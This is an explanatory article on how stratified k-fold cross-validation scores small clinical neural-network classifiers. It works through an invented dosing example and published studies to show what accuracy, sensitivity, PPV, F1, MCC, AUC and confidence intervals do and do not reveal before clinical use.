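# Evaluating clinical neural-network classifiers with stratified cross-validation: what accuracy figures show and do not show before clinical use

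## How a small clinical classifier is built and scored

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns a patient's recorded characteristics into a predicted outcome, class or dose. These inputs may include age, weight, blood results and other medicines. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, describes their main use as supporting clinical decisions, such as whether to order further tests or start a treatment. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 400 for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but observe that very few models enter routine practice.

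Many newer models are neural networks trained on the records of a few dozen to a few hundred patients. Studies of these models often lead with a single figure, such as 90% accuracy, from stratified k-fold cross-validation. This method tests a model on patients held back from its training when there are too few patients for a separate test group. It is easy to read too much into the figure, particularly if the model will be used to help choose a drug dose.

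Dosing is hard for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is small. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, are two examples. The same standard dose can affect two patients very differently because age, weight, organ function, other illnesses and other medicines change how the body handles the drug. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* (Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of AI dosing models for such drugs, with between 108 and 10,362 patients per study. Most of those models predict a number, such as a daily dose or a blood level. A simpler kind of model is a classifier, which predicts a class, such as whether a patient should have the standard dose or a reduced one.

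The running example is an invented study. A hospital has records of 100 patients who took a certain drug, with eight characteristics for each patient. According to the records, 20 patients needed a reduced dose and 80 did well on the standard one. The hospital wants a network that can tell the two groups apart using only the eight characteristics.

### From a patient's record to a predicted class

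A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network of fully connected layers: every unit in one layer passes its output to every unit in the next. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (2026) gives the general equations. With one hidden layer between input and output they reduce to

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{p} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\mathsf{T}}h + c),$$

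where $x$ is the list of a patient's inputs, $W$ and $w$ are the weights, $b$ and $c$ are constants known as biases, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability, here the probability that the patient needs a reduced dose.

The analyst first puts the inputs on a common scale by subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations older than average, with kidney function one standard deviation below average, then has inputs of 1.5 and −1.0. Suppose one hidden unit has a weight of 0.8 on age, −1.2 on kidney function, zero on everything else, and a bias of −0.5. Its weighted sum is 0.8 × 1.5 + (−1.2) × (−1.0) − 0.5 = 1.9. The unit then applies an activation function to this sum, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero,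 so the output is 1.9. For a younger patient with better kidney function (−0.5 and 1.0), the sum is −2.1 and the output is zero. Without this nonlinear step, the hidden layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

The output unit takes a weighted sum of all the hidden outputs and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A sum of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60. Patients whose probability is above a cut-off, most often 0.5, are classified as "reduced dose". The analyst, not the network, sets the cut-off, and a lower one would flag more patients.

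Training sets the network's weights, which start as small random numbers, so the first predictions are uninformative. A loss function measures the predictions' error. The usual one, cross-entropy, is $-\ln \hat{p}$ for a patient who needed the reduced dose and $-\ln(1-\hat{p})$ for one who did not, averaged over the training patients. For a patient who needed the reduced dose, a predicted probability of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.05, which is a confident mistake, gives 3.0. Gradient descent then calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In *Evaluating risk factors affecting chronic wound healing*, a fairly typical small study, the network had seven inputs and hidden layers of eight and four units. Training used batches of 32 patients and ran for at most 500 passes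 through the data, stopping early after 20 passes without improvement.

### Why the training patients cannot supply the score

That wound-healing network has 105 weights and biases, a modest number for 160 training patients. The network in the running example has 201 if it has 20 hidden units. *Peptidomic-Based Prediction Model for Coronary Heart Disease Using a Multilayer Perceptron* (Celis-Porras, 2025) used three hidden layers of 60 units, or about 10,500 weights and biases, for data from 82 people with coronary disease and 345 without. *Machine Learning-Based Algorithm for Tacrolimus Dose Optimization in Hospitalized Kidney Transplant Patients* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fitted roughly 600,000 weights to 1,351 records from 87 patients to predict the next day's tacrolimus level.

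With so many adjustable numbers, a network can memorize the answers in its training data without finding any pattern that holds for other people. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ cases with $d$ inputs. For 100 patients with eight inputs each, 208 weights are enough.

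A network with one hidden unit per patient can fit the labels of all 100 patients, even if the labels are random. Eight weights combine each patient's inputs into a single number, different for every patient, which puts the patients in order. The hidden units share these weights but have different biases, so the first unit is active for every patient, the second for all but the first patient, the third for all but the first two, and so on. The output weights are then set in the same order. The first makes the first patient's answer correct. The second corrects the second patient's answer without changing the first, because the second unit is zero for the first patient. Each remaining weight corrects one more patient in the same way, until all 100 answers are correct. *MarkerScout* (2026), a framework for predicting biomarkers, uses an ordinary hidden layer of 100 units, which is wide enough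 for this construction.

A proof that such weights exist does not show that gradient descent will find them, so Zhang and colleagues also tested this by experiment. They took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced the labels with random ones and trained several networks without changing any settings. An MLP with three hidden layers of 512 units got 100% of the training images right and 10.5% of the test images (guessing would get 10%). When trained on the true labels, the same network got 52% of the test images right, but its training score was still 100%.

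Logistic regression, like a neural network, can appear too accurate when it is scored on the same patients used to fit it. In their article on evaluation, Collins and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to samples of trauma patients, using four real predictors of death and ten noise variables. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that a random patient who died gets a higher score than a random survivor. A model fitted to the full data of about 20,000 patients had an AUC of 0.815. When models were fitted to small samples and scored on the same patients, their AUCs ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were on average well above the true value.

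Many networks with more weights than patients still do well on new patients, but only testing on patients outside the training data can show whether a particular network does.

### The stratified k-fold procedure

The network can be tested on patients set aside from training. With 100 patients, however, a test group of 20 would contain only about four who needed the reduced dose, and the network could not train on any of the 20. Cross-validation addresses both problems by putting each patient in the test group once. For the running example, with k = 5, it works as follows.

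1. Sort the patients by recorded class: 20 who needed a reduced dose, 80 who did not.
2. Shuffle each class and deal it out, like cards, into five groups called folds. Each fold receives four reduced-dose patients and 16 standard-dose patients.
3. Put the first fold aside. Train a network, from fresh random weights, on the 80 patients in the other four folds.
4. Apply that network to the 20 patients in the first fold and write down its predictions.
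5. Do the same with each of the other folds put aside in turn, discarding the old network every time.
6. Compare the 100 predictions with the 100 recorded classes.

In stratified cross-validation, patients are sorted by class before being dealt into folds, which prevents any fold from ending up with hardly any patients of the rarer class. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of HER2 Status from Whole-Brain MRI* (2026) dealt 135 patients with breast cancer that had spread to the brain into five folds of 27, each with 14 patients positive for the tumour marker HER2 and 13 negative. Often the numbers do not divide evenly. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Power of Thermography in Breast Cancer* (Cruz-Ramírez, Mezura-Montes and colleagues, 2013) used ten folds for 98 patients, of whom only 21 were healthy, so the most even split puts two healthy patients in each of nine folds and three in the other.

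The number of folds is largely a matter of custom. Ten owes much of its popularity to Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995), while five is the default in scikit-learn's `sklearn.model_selection.StratifiedKFold`, a standard tool for stratified cross-validation. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), consider either a reasonable starting point but warn against making ten a universal rule. If every fold is to contain the rarer class, there cannot be more folds than patients in that class.

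Anything the analyst estimates from data should be estimated again in each round, using only the training folds. *MarkerScout*, for example, did this for the averages and standard deviations it used for rescaling. Choices such as the size of the network or when to stop training also require data, and the HER2 study used 22 of each round's 108 training patients to make them.

After the last round there are five networks, and normally none of them is put into use. Collins and colleagues describe the models built inside the loop as temporary and say the model for use comes from repeating the same steps on all the data. In the running example, this is a sixth network, trained on all 100 patients. The cross-validated figure serves as the estimate of its performance, because no patients are left to test it on. This is internal validation, which means estimating a model's performance by reusing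 the dataset on which it was developed.

### Counting the results

Suppose that the predictions in the running example come out as follows.

| | Model's answer: reduced dose | Model's answer: standard dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed reduced dose | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not need it | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. The class the model is meant to detect is called "positive", so a positive patient here is one who needed the reduced dose. The 12 positive patients the model detected are true positives, and the 8 it missed are false negatives. The 2 patients it wrongly flagged are false positives, and the 78 it correctly did not flag are true negatives. The usual performance measures are all ratios of these counts.

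| Measure | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients whose predicted class equals the recorded one | (12 + 78) / 100 = 90% |
| Prevalence | Share of all patients who are positive | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of positive patients whom the model detects | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Specificity | Share of negative patients whom it leaves alone | 78 / 80 = 97.5% |
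| Positive predictive value, or precision | Share of flagged patients who are truly positive | 12 / 14 = 86% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who are truly negative | 78 / 86 = 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 79% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 24 / 34 = 0.71 |

Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to mix up because both have the 12 detected patients as the numerator. The denominator is everyone who needed the reduced dose for sensitivity, and everyone the model flagged for positive predictive value.

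The table pools the predictions from all five folds. Many studies instead calculate each measure within each fold and report the average, which can give a different result for some measures. If the folds yielded 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 detected patients and 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1 false alarms, their accuracies would be 100%, 95%, 85%, 90% and 80%. These average to 90%, the same as the pooled accuracy, because the folds are of equal size. The positive predictive values average to 83%, while the pooled value is 86%. Baygin and colleagues favour pooling for the main result because a reader can then recompute every measure from four counts.

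Celis-Porras reports a mean accuracy of 90.72% over ten folds but 95.65% on the final fold, where the network got 66 of 69 cases right. The abstract gives the sensitivity and specificity from that final fold and omits the ten-fold mean accuracy.

### From 90% accurate to fit for dosing

Celis-Porras concludes that the results support the potential clinical use of such networks alongside existing tests. Other researchers draw more limited conclusions. *Baseline Neutrophil-to-Lymphocyte Ratio Stratifies Early Trichoscopic Response to Platelet-Rich Plasma–Based Regimens*, which applied MLPs to 111 patients being treated for hair loss, presents its internally validated results as grounds for more research, with tests on outside patients still needed before any clinical use.

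The invented model's 90% accuracy does not by itself show that it is fit to inform dosing. That conclusion also requires at least the following premises.

1. **The percentage counts what matters.** Accuracy gives the 8 missed patients and the 2 false alarms the same weight per head, and it would be the wrong summary if doctors cared mainly about the misses.
2. **It is precise.** Another 100 patients from the same hospital would have produced a figure close to 90%.
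3. **The held-out patients were new to the model.** No information about them reached the network, or the choice of network, by any route.
4. **Future patients are similar.** The people whose doses the model will influence resemble the 100 in the study, and their hospitals measure and record things in the same way.
5. **The probabilities are right.** Among patients for whom the output is 0.60, about 60 in 100 really do need the reduced dose.
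6. **The recorded dose was the right one.** The network learned to reproduce the records, so any mistakes in past prescribing are now part of its target.
7. **The remaining errors are tolerable.** Eight patients in 100 would get more of the drug than they should and two would get less, and the damage from this is acceptable.
8. **Use of the model helps patients.** Those whose doctors consult it fare better than they would have done under ordinary care.

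One premise can fail while the others hold. A model might have a precise, honestly measured accuracy and excellent probabilities, and still reproduce a habit of overdosing the elderly. The premises also need different evidence. The study's own data and code may be enough to check for leaks, but reanalyzing 100 old records cannot establish what happens to patients once doctors start to follow the model's advice.

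Evidence on patient outcomes is scarce. Alaqab and colleagues found that most of the dosing studies in their review measured predictive accuracy but not patient outcomes. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* reviewed 14 studies with a total of 122,400 patients. Only three reported any safety outcome, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

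## What the accuracy percentage counts and what it hides

The network in the running example has an accuracy of 90%. A rule that gives all 100 patients the standard dose, without looking at their records, is right about the 80 who did well on it, so its accuracy is 80%. The network makes 10 errors where the rule makes 20.

The percentage also doesn't show which errors the network makes. This network missed 8 of the 20 patients who needed a reduced dose and wrongly flagged 2 others. A network that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 10 others would also score 90%, yet it would leave nobody on too high a dose.

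Accuracy depends on the class mix as well, because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence $\pi$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}.$$

In the example, accuracy is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.90. If the network kept the same sensitivity and specificity in other hospitals, its accuracy would be 79% where half the patients need a reduced dose and 95.6% where only 5% do. Giving everyone the standard dose would be 95% accurate at that 5% prevalence, and below 4% it would be more accurate than the network. For this reason, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracies between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

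### A network for predicting oral cancer

Oral leukoplakia is a white patch in the mouth that occasionally turns into cancer. Pontes, Araújo and colleagues (*Predicting Malignant Transformation in Oral Leukoplakia*, 2025) trained an MLP to predict which patches would do so. Of 878 cases, 35 had become cancerous, and 18 of those had usable tissue. The researchers drew 120 of the remaining cases at random, and 79 were usable. For each of these 97 patients, the network took 27 features as input, including age, sex, the site of the patch, signs of abnormal growth under the microscope and measurements of the cells' DNA content. It had hidden layers of 20, 12 and 12 units, so it had 994 weights and biases to fit using about 78 training patients.

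Pontes and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation in three ways: plain, stratified, and stratified with the cancer cases in the training folds repeated until both classes were equally common. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five folds. The error counts follow from pooled rates that the study also reports.

| Scheme | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
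| Plain k-fold | 82.7% ± 10.6 | 25.0% ± 35.4 | 96.4% ± 5.5 | 17 |
| Stratified | 89.7% ± 8.0 | 53.3% ± 40.2 | 97.5% ± 3.4 | 10 |
| Stratified, cancer cases repeated | 91.8% ± 7.6 | 73.3% ± 30.8 | 96.3% ± 3.4 | 8 |
| "No cancer" for everyone | 81.4% | 0% | 100% | 18 |

Under plain k-fold cross-validation, the network was 82.7% accurate but found only 4 of the 18 cancers. It made one fewer error than a rule that never predicts cancer.

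The published counts are slightly inconsistent. For the third scheme, the risk table puts 71 cancer-free patients in the low-risk group and 3 in the high-risk group, which accounts for only 74 of the 79. The odds ratio printed beside these counts, 67.6, equals (13 × 78) / (5 × 3), which requires 78 cancer-free patients in the low-risk group and 81 in total. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that Fazekas and Kovács have developed tests for finding such inconsistencies in published scores.

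### Whether the higher percentages show a better network

Plain and stratified k-fold cross-validation differ only in how they assign patients to folds, although Pontes and colleagues credit stratification with a notable improvement in sensitivity. The procedure for building the network is the same, and so is the final network trained on all the patients, apart from its random starting weights. The 7-point gap is between two estimates of the same procedure's accuracy, so it cannot show that one network is better than the other.

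Repeating the cancer cases changes how the network is trained, so it could affect how many cancers the network finds. With 18 cancers, each stratified fold holds three or four, and the published averages and standard deviations are detailed enough to work out how many the network found in each. In the three folds with four cancers, it found 4, 3 and 1, both with and without the repeats. In the two folds with three cancers, it found 2 and 0 without the repeats, and 3 and 2 with them. The whole rise in average sensitivity, from 53% to 73%, therefore comes from three patients, and there was also one more false alarm.

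A rough test is to compare this with coin tosses. If nothing else changed, three patients went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Four tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 10 times in 16, so the study does not show that repeating the cases helped. But compared with predicting "no cancer" for everyone, the third scheme gets 13 patients right that this rule gets wrong, and 3 wrong that it gets right. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, so the features probably do carry some information about future cancer, as long as nothing about the held-out patients leaked into the network.

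The standard deviations of 8 to 11 points also come mostly from the small folds. With about 20 patients per fold, each patient accounts for 5 points of accuracy, and a network with a true accuracy of 90% would have a standard deviation of nearly 7 points by chance alone. Baygin and colleagues caution that the standard deviation describes differences among folds and is not automatically an uncertainty interval.

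Many researchers instead run a standard significance test, such as a paired t-test, on the fold scores. Such tests assume that the scores are independent, but any two rounds of cross-validation share most of their training patients. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* that 97% of 210 studies in high-impact journals ignored this problem. In their simulations of ten-fold cross-validation, when there was no real difference, such tests gave a significant result 19% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the cross-validation many times raised that rate towards 100%.

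### What a flag means when the disease is rarer

Under the third scheme, 13 of the 16 patients the network flagged developed cancer, a positive predictive value of 81%. That figure depends on how Pontes and colleagues assembled their sample. They had usable tissue from about half of the patches that became cancerous but included fewer than a tenth of those that did not, so cancer developed in 19% of the study sample, compared with 4% of the series it came from.

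Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value at any prevalence:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

The study's pooled sensitivity and specificity are 72% and 96%. Of 1,000 patients like those in the source series, 40 would develop cancer, and the network would flag 29 of them. It would also flag 4% of the other 960, or 38 people. Only 29 of the 67 flagged patients, about 43%, would develop cancer. Pontes and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found a transformation rate of 7.9%. At that rate, 61% of flagged patients would develop cancer.

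The estimate of 43% is uncertain because the specificity was calculated from only three false alarms. Two false alarms would have given an estimate of about 55%, and four about 38%. The estimate also holds only if sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in the wider series.

Accuracy, by contrast, would be higher than in the study. At a prevalence of 4%, the network would be right about 95% of patients, slightly below the 96% for a rule that told every patient they would not get cancer. But the network would find 29 of the 40 future cancers, all of which the rule would miss. A flag that is right 43% of the time may be good enough to justify extra check-ups but not surgery. Pontes and colleagues suggest that the model could help identify patients for both check-ups and surgery, after validation in larger groups.

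### Balanced accuracy, F1, Matthews correlation and AUC

Researchers have proposed several replacements for accuracy when one class is rare. The table shows three of them for the running example, the same network at a prevalence of 5%, and the rule that gives everyone the standard dose.

| Measure | Network, prevalence 20% | Same network, prevalence 5% | Standard dose for everyone, prevalence 20% |
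|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79% | 79% | 50% |
| F1 score | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.66 | 0.56 | Undefined, usually set to 0 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not change with prevalence, and a rule that ignores the patient's data always scores 50%. But it still fixes how much each type of error counts. With 20 positive and 80 negative patients, one missed positive lowers it as much as four false alarms. That ratio comes from the class mix, and there is no reason to expect it to match the harm to patients.

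The F1 score combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, and leaves out the true negatives. In the running example, those are the 78 patients for whom the network correctly predicted the standard dose. The score also depends on which class the analyst calls positive. With "standard dose" as the positive class, the same predictions have an F1 of 0.94 instead of 0.71.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and recorded classes, and uses all four counts:

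$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the true positives and negatives, and $FP$ and $FN$ the false ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing. *Performance metrics in machine learning* cites Chicco and Jurman as preferring it to both accuracy and F1. But it varies with prevalence, and a value of 0.66 tells a doctor little about how many patients the network would miss.

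The AUC (here the ranking measure, not the pharmacologists' measure of drug exposure) needs no cut-off. In the running example, pairing each of the 20 patients who needed the reduced dose with each of the 80 who did not gives 1,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the patient who needed the reduced dose has the higher predicted probability. Because only the order of the probabilities matters, the AUC would stay the same if every probability were a hundred times too small, but no patient would reach the cut-off of 0.5. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend the AUC but add that no AUC value makes a model "useful", because the AUC does not take the consequences of errors into account.

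Which model looks best can depend on the measure used. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports experiments on 2,047 datasets, where switching measures changed the ranking of models on 31% of the datasets.

### Pooling the folds or averaging them

Accuracy is the same whether results from equal-sized folds are pooled or averaged, but F1 and AUC may differ. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz (2010) ran four-fold cross-validation on 1,504 documents, of which only 15 were positive. F1 was 58% when they added up the counts from all folds, 69% when they averaged the four folds' F1 scores, and 73% when they averaged precision (the positive predictive value) and recall (the sensitivity) across folds and then calculated F1 from those averages.

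The differences arise because precision and F1 are ratios whose denominators vary from fold to fold. In an extreme case, the plain k-fold result for leukoplakia, the average precision was 22% but the pooled precision was 57%, or 4 correct flags out of 7. The published figures fit a run in which the network flagged nobody in three folds. Precision in such a fold is zero divided by zero, which the average counts as 0%. Some software skips these folds, which makes the score too high. In a second example from Forman and Scholz, F1 calculated from average precision and recall was 68% with one such fold counted as 0% and 91% with that fold skipped. F1 calculated from the summed counts was 77%.

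To test the methods, Forman and Scholz ran a million simulations of a classifier with a known F1 of 80%. Only the F1 computed from the summed counts was almost free of bias, so they recommend that method.

For AUC, Forman and Scholz recommend averaging the folds' figures instead of pooling their predictions. Each fold has its own network, and one network may give higher probabilities than another. Suppose that in one fold the positive patients all get 0.4 and the negative ones 0.2, while in a second fold with the same mix of patients they get 0.8 and 0.6. Each network ranks its own patients perfectly, so the average AUC is 100%. After pooling, the negative patients of the second fold rank above the positive patients of the first, and the AUC drops to 75%. In Forman and Scholz's real data, the average AUC was 92% and the pooled AUC 80% for a class with 38 positive documents. Averaging also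 has a weakness in small studies. With three cancer patients and about 16 others in a fold, each fold's AUC is based on fewer than 50 pairs of a cancer patient and another patient.

### Guidance on accuracy, and the case for keeping it

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for medical models and rated accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and MCC "inadvisable". They object mainly that these measures are improper at most cut-offs doctors would use, meaning that incorrect probabilities can score better on average than the correct ones. In a simulation with known true probabilities and a cut-off of 10%, the correct model had an accuracy of 41%, while a deliberately distorted version had 74%.

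Van Calster and colleagues also give a real example, a model called ADNEX that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, its probabilities were too low on average. Correcting them moved more women above a 10% cut-off, which caught about 13 more cancers but caused about 105 more false alarms. A 10% cut-off means accepting up to nine false alarms for each cancer found, so the correction was a slight improvement, yet accuracy at that cut-off fell from 79% to 69%.

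*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) recommends replacing accuracy with the AUC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome group. Another version of the paper makes the same recommendations. Studies may also report sensitivity together with specificity, and the two predictive values together, as descriptive extras.

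Others see more use for accuracy. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) treats it as a valuable but incomplete first measure. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) argues that when a system's final output is a class, the evaluation should score the classes at the cut-off that will be used. The AUC instead summarises performance across every possible cut-off. The guide recommends expected cost, which gives each kind of error its own weight, and advises against F1 and MCC. When all errors have equal weight, expected cost equals one minus accuracy, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) also shows.

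Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is reasonable only in some settings. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) consider accuracy meaningful if the two errors are equally harmful, prevalence is stable and people agree on the trade-off, and they think this is rare in practice. They also used a language model to help survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, and AUC was the most common at the health conference.

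For the dosing network, the disagreement is about the cut-off. At 0.5, accuracy is a fair score in Van Calster and colleagues' sense, because no other probabilities can be expected to score higher than the correct ones. But 0.5 is the right cut-off only if leaving a patient on too high a dose is exactly as bad as reducing a dose needlessly. A hospital that considered overdoses worse would use a lower cut-off and accept more false alarms, and the network's accuracy could then fall even as its advice became safer.

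## What stratified cross-validation estimates, and how precisely in a small sample

In the running example, the hospital would use the sixth network, but the 90% accuracy comes from testing the other five. That figure may not apply to the sixth network, and another 100 patients might not have given a similar figure.

### The final network and the average network

A doctor needs to know how accurate the sixth network would be across all the future patients it might be used on. But cross-validation could also be estimating the average accuracy of the networks the hospital would produce if it repeated its study many times, each time with 100 new patients from the same population and a newly trained network. That average would describe the hospital's way of building networks rather than any single network.

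*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) proves that, in linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on different samples from the same population better than it estimates the error of the particular model fitted to the data at hand. Linear regression predicts a number, such as a daily dose, from a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights chosen to minimize the squared errors in the training data. The proof assumes that the true relationship is also a weighted sum of the inputs, plus normally distributed noise with the same spread for every patient.

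1. How well the fitted model predicts for new patients depends only on its weights.
2. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the patients' outcomes and the values the model fits to them. Adding a weighted sum of the inputs to the outcomes would change each held-out prediction by exactly as much as the outcome, so the score would stay the same.
3. For given inputs, the weights and the residuals are statistically independent.

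Among studies with the same inputs, the cross-validation score is unrelated to whether the fitted model is better or worse than usual. Bates and colleagues point out that a score from a different dataset with the same inputs would be just as useful for judging the model.

There is no such proof for neural networks. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the score and the final model's own error, and the score was only slightly closer to the average error than to the final model's error. It is safest to treat the 90% as describing the hospital's training procedure. If a few unusual patients or unlucky starting weights made the sixth network worse than usual, the 90% would hardly reflect it.

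*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the performance of one particular model. The method scores the model on cases set aside from training, then moves this score towards the average from many other random splits. The adjustment is larger when the single score is noisy or when models from different splits perform alike. In a test on bicycle-rental data, with models trained on 80 records and scored on 220, the estimate's typical error was about 6% smaller than that of either the single score or the cross-validation average. Because the model must not have seen the cases set aside, the hospital would have to use a network trained on only some of its patients.

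Each of the five networks in the running example also trained on only 80 patients, which usually makes cross-validation slightly underestimate the accuracy of a network trained on all 100. In one of Bates and colleagues' simulations, logistic regression with 20 inputs and 100 cases had an average error of 28.7%, while ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90 cases, gave an estimate of 30.4%.

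### What stratification changes

Without stratification, a random fold of 20 patients would contain an average of four who needed the reduced dose, but about one time in 20 it would contain one or none. The network does much worse on these patients than on the rest, so differences in class mix would increase the variance of a single fold's accuracy by about a quarter. The pooled accuracy is less sensitive to the mix in each fold because it counts each of the 100 patients once, however they are divided. Stratification affects it only by giving every network a training group with the same class mix.

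Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured the effect of stratification on four image networks used to detect tumour tissue in lymph-node scans. Each split had 400 images for training and 100 for testing, and the two classes were equally common. The table shows the variance of the accuracy score without stratification divided by its variance with stratification, so a ratio above 1 means that stratification reduced the variance.

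| Network | One split | Average of 20 splits |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| WideResNet101 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.99 | 1.49 |

For the first three networks, every ratio is compatible with stratification having no effect. The fourth had learned little and often gave nearly the same answer for every image, so its score depended mostly on the class mix of the test images. These ratios come from balanced classes and do not transfer directly to a study with 20 patients in one class and 80 in the other. In such a study too, though, stratification helps most when a model does much better on one class than on the other.

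Stratification can also remove a bias that affects leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every fold is a single patient. For example, if a dataset has 50 patients from each of two classes, consider a rule that always predicts the more common class in its training data. Leaving out one patient makes that patient's class the less common one, so the rule is wrong for all 100 patients, even though it would be right half the time on new patients.

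The same thing happens, less visibly, to the AUC. In the running example, leaving out a patient who needed the reduced dose leaves 19 such patients among 99, or 19.2%. Leaving out any other patient leaves 20 among 99, or 20.2%. A network that had learned nothing would tend to predict roughly the average of its training data, so it would give patients who needed the reduced dose slightly lower probabilities than everyone else. Pooling these predictions would give an AUC well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports a mean AUC of 0.23 for logistic regression on random data, but 0.48 for two other kinds of model.

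In their simulations, stratification removed the bias only when every fold had the same proportion of positive cases. With five cases left out at a time and 20% of cases positive, each fold could hold exactly one positive case, and the mean AUC was 0.50. With 10% positive, an even split was impossible, and the AUC stayed below 0.45. The running example divides evenly into folds, but the 18 cancers in the leukoplakia study did not. Austin and colleagues propose dropping one random patient of the opposite class from the training data each time. In four published medical analyses this raised the AUC by only about 0.005 to 0.02, so the bias seems to be small when a model has learned something useful.

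Stratification balances only the recorded classes. The running example has only 20 patients who needed a reduced dose. If they came from two hospitals and each took one of three dose levels, they would form six groups of about three patients each, too few to put one from each group in all five folds.

Making the folds more alike in other ways does not add information either. Kärkkäinen (*On Cross-Validation for MLP Model Evaluation*, 2014) trained MLPs on 210 image segments, 30 from each of seven classes. Ordinary stratified folds gave error rates of 12.4% and 11.9% in two runs, with standard deviations across folds of 6.4 and 7.9 points. A method that also spread similar cases across folds reduced the standard deviations to about 4 points, but the error rates were much the same, at 13.8% and 12.4%.

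### Intervals for the running example

If the 100 answers were independent trials of one fixed network, like tosses of a biased coin, a textbook formula would give the uncertainty. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, list several. One of them, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

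where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of patients behind it, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94.5% |
| Sensitivity | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Specificity | 78 of 80 | 97.5% | 91% to 99% |
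| Positive predictive value | 12 of 14 | 86% | 60% to 96% |

The interval for sensitivity is more than three times as wide as the one for accuracy because only 20 patients needed the reduced dose. Out of every 20 such patients in future, the network might miss anywhere from about four to about 12. To estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, the hospital would need data on about 92 such patients, or about 460 patients in all.

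### Why the true uncertainty is larger

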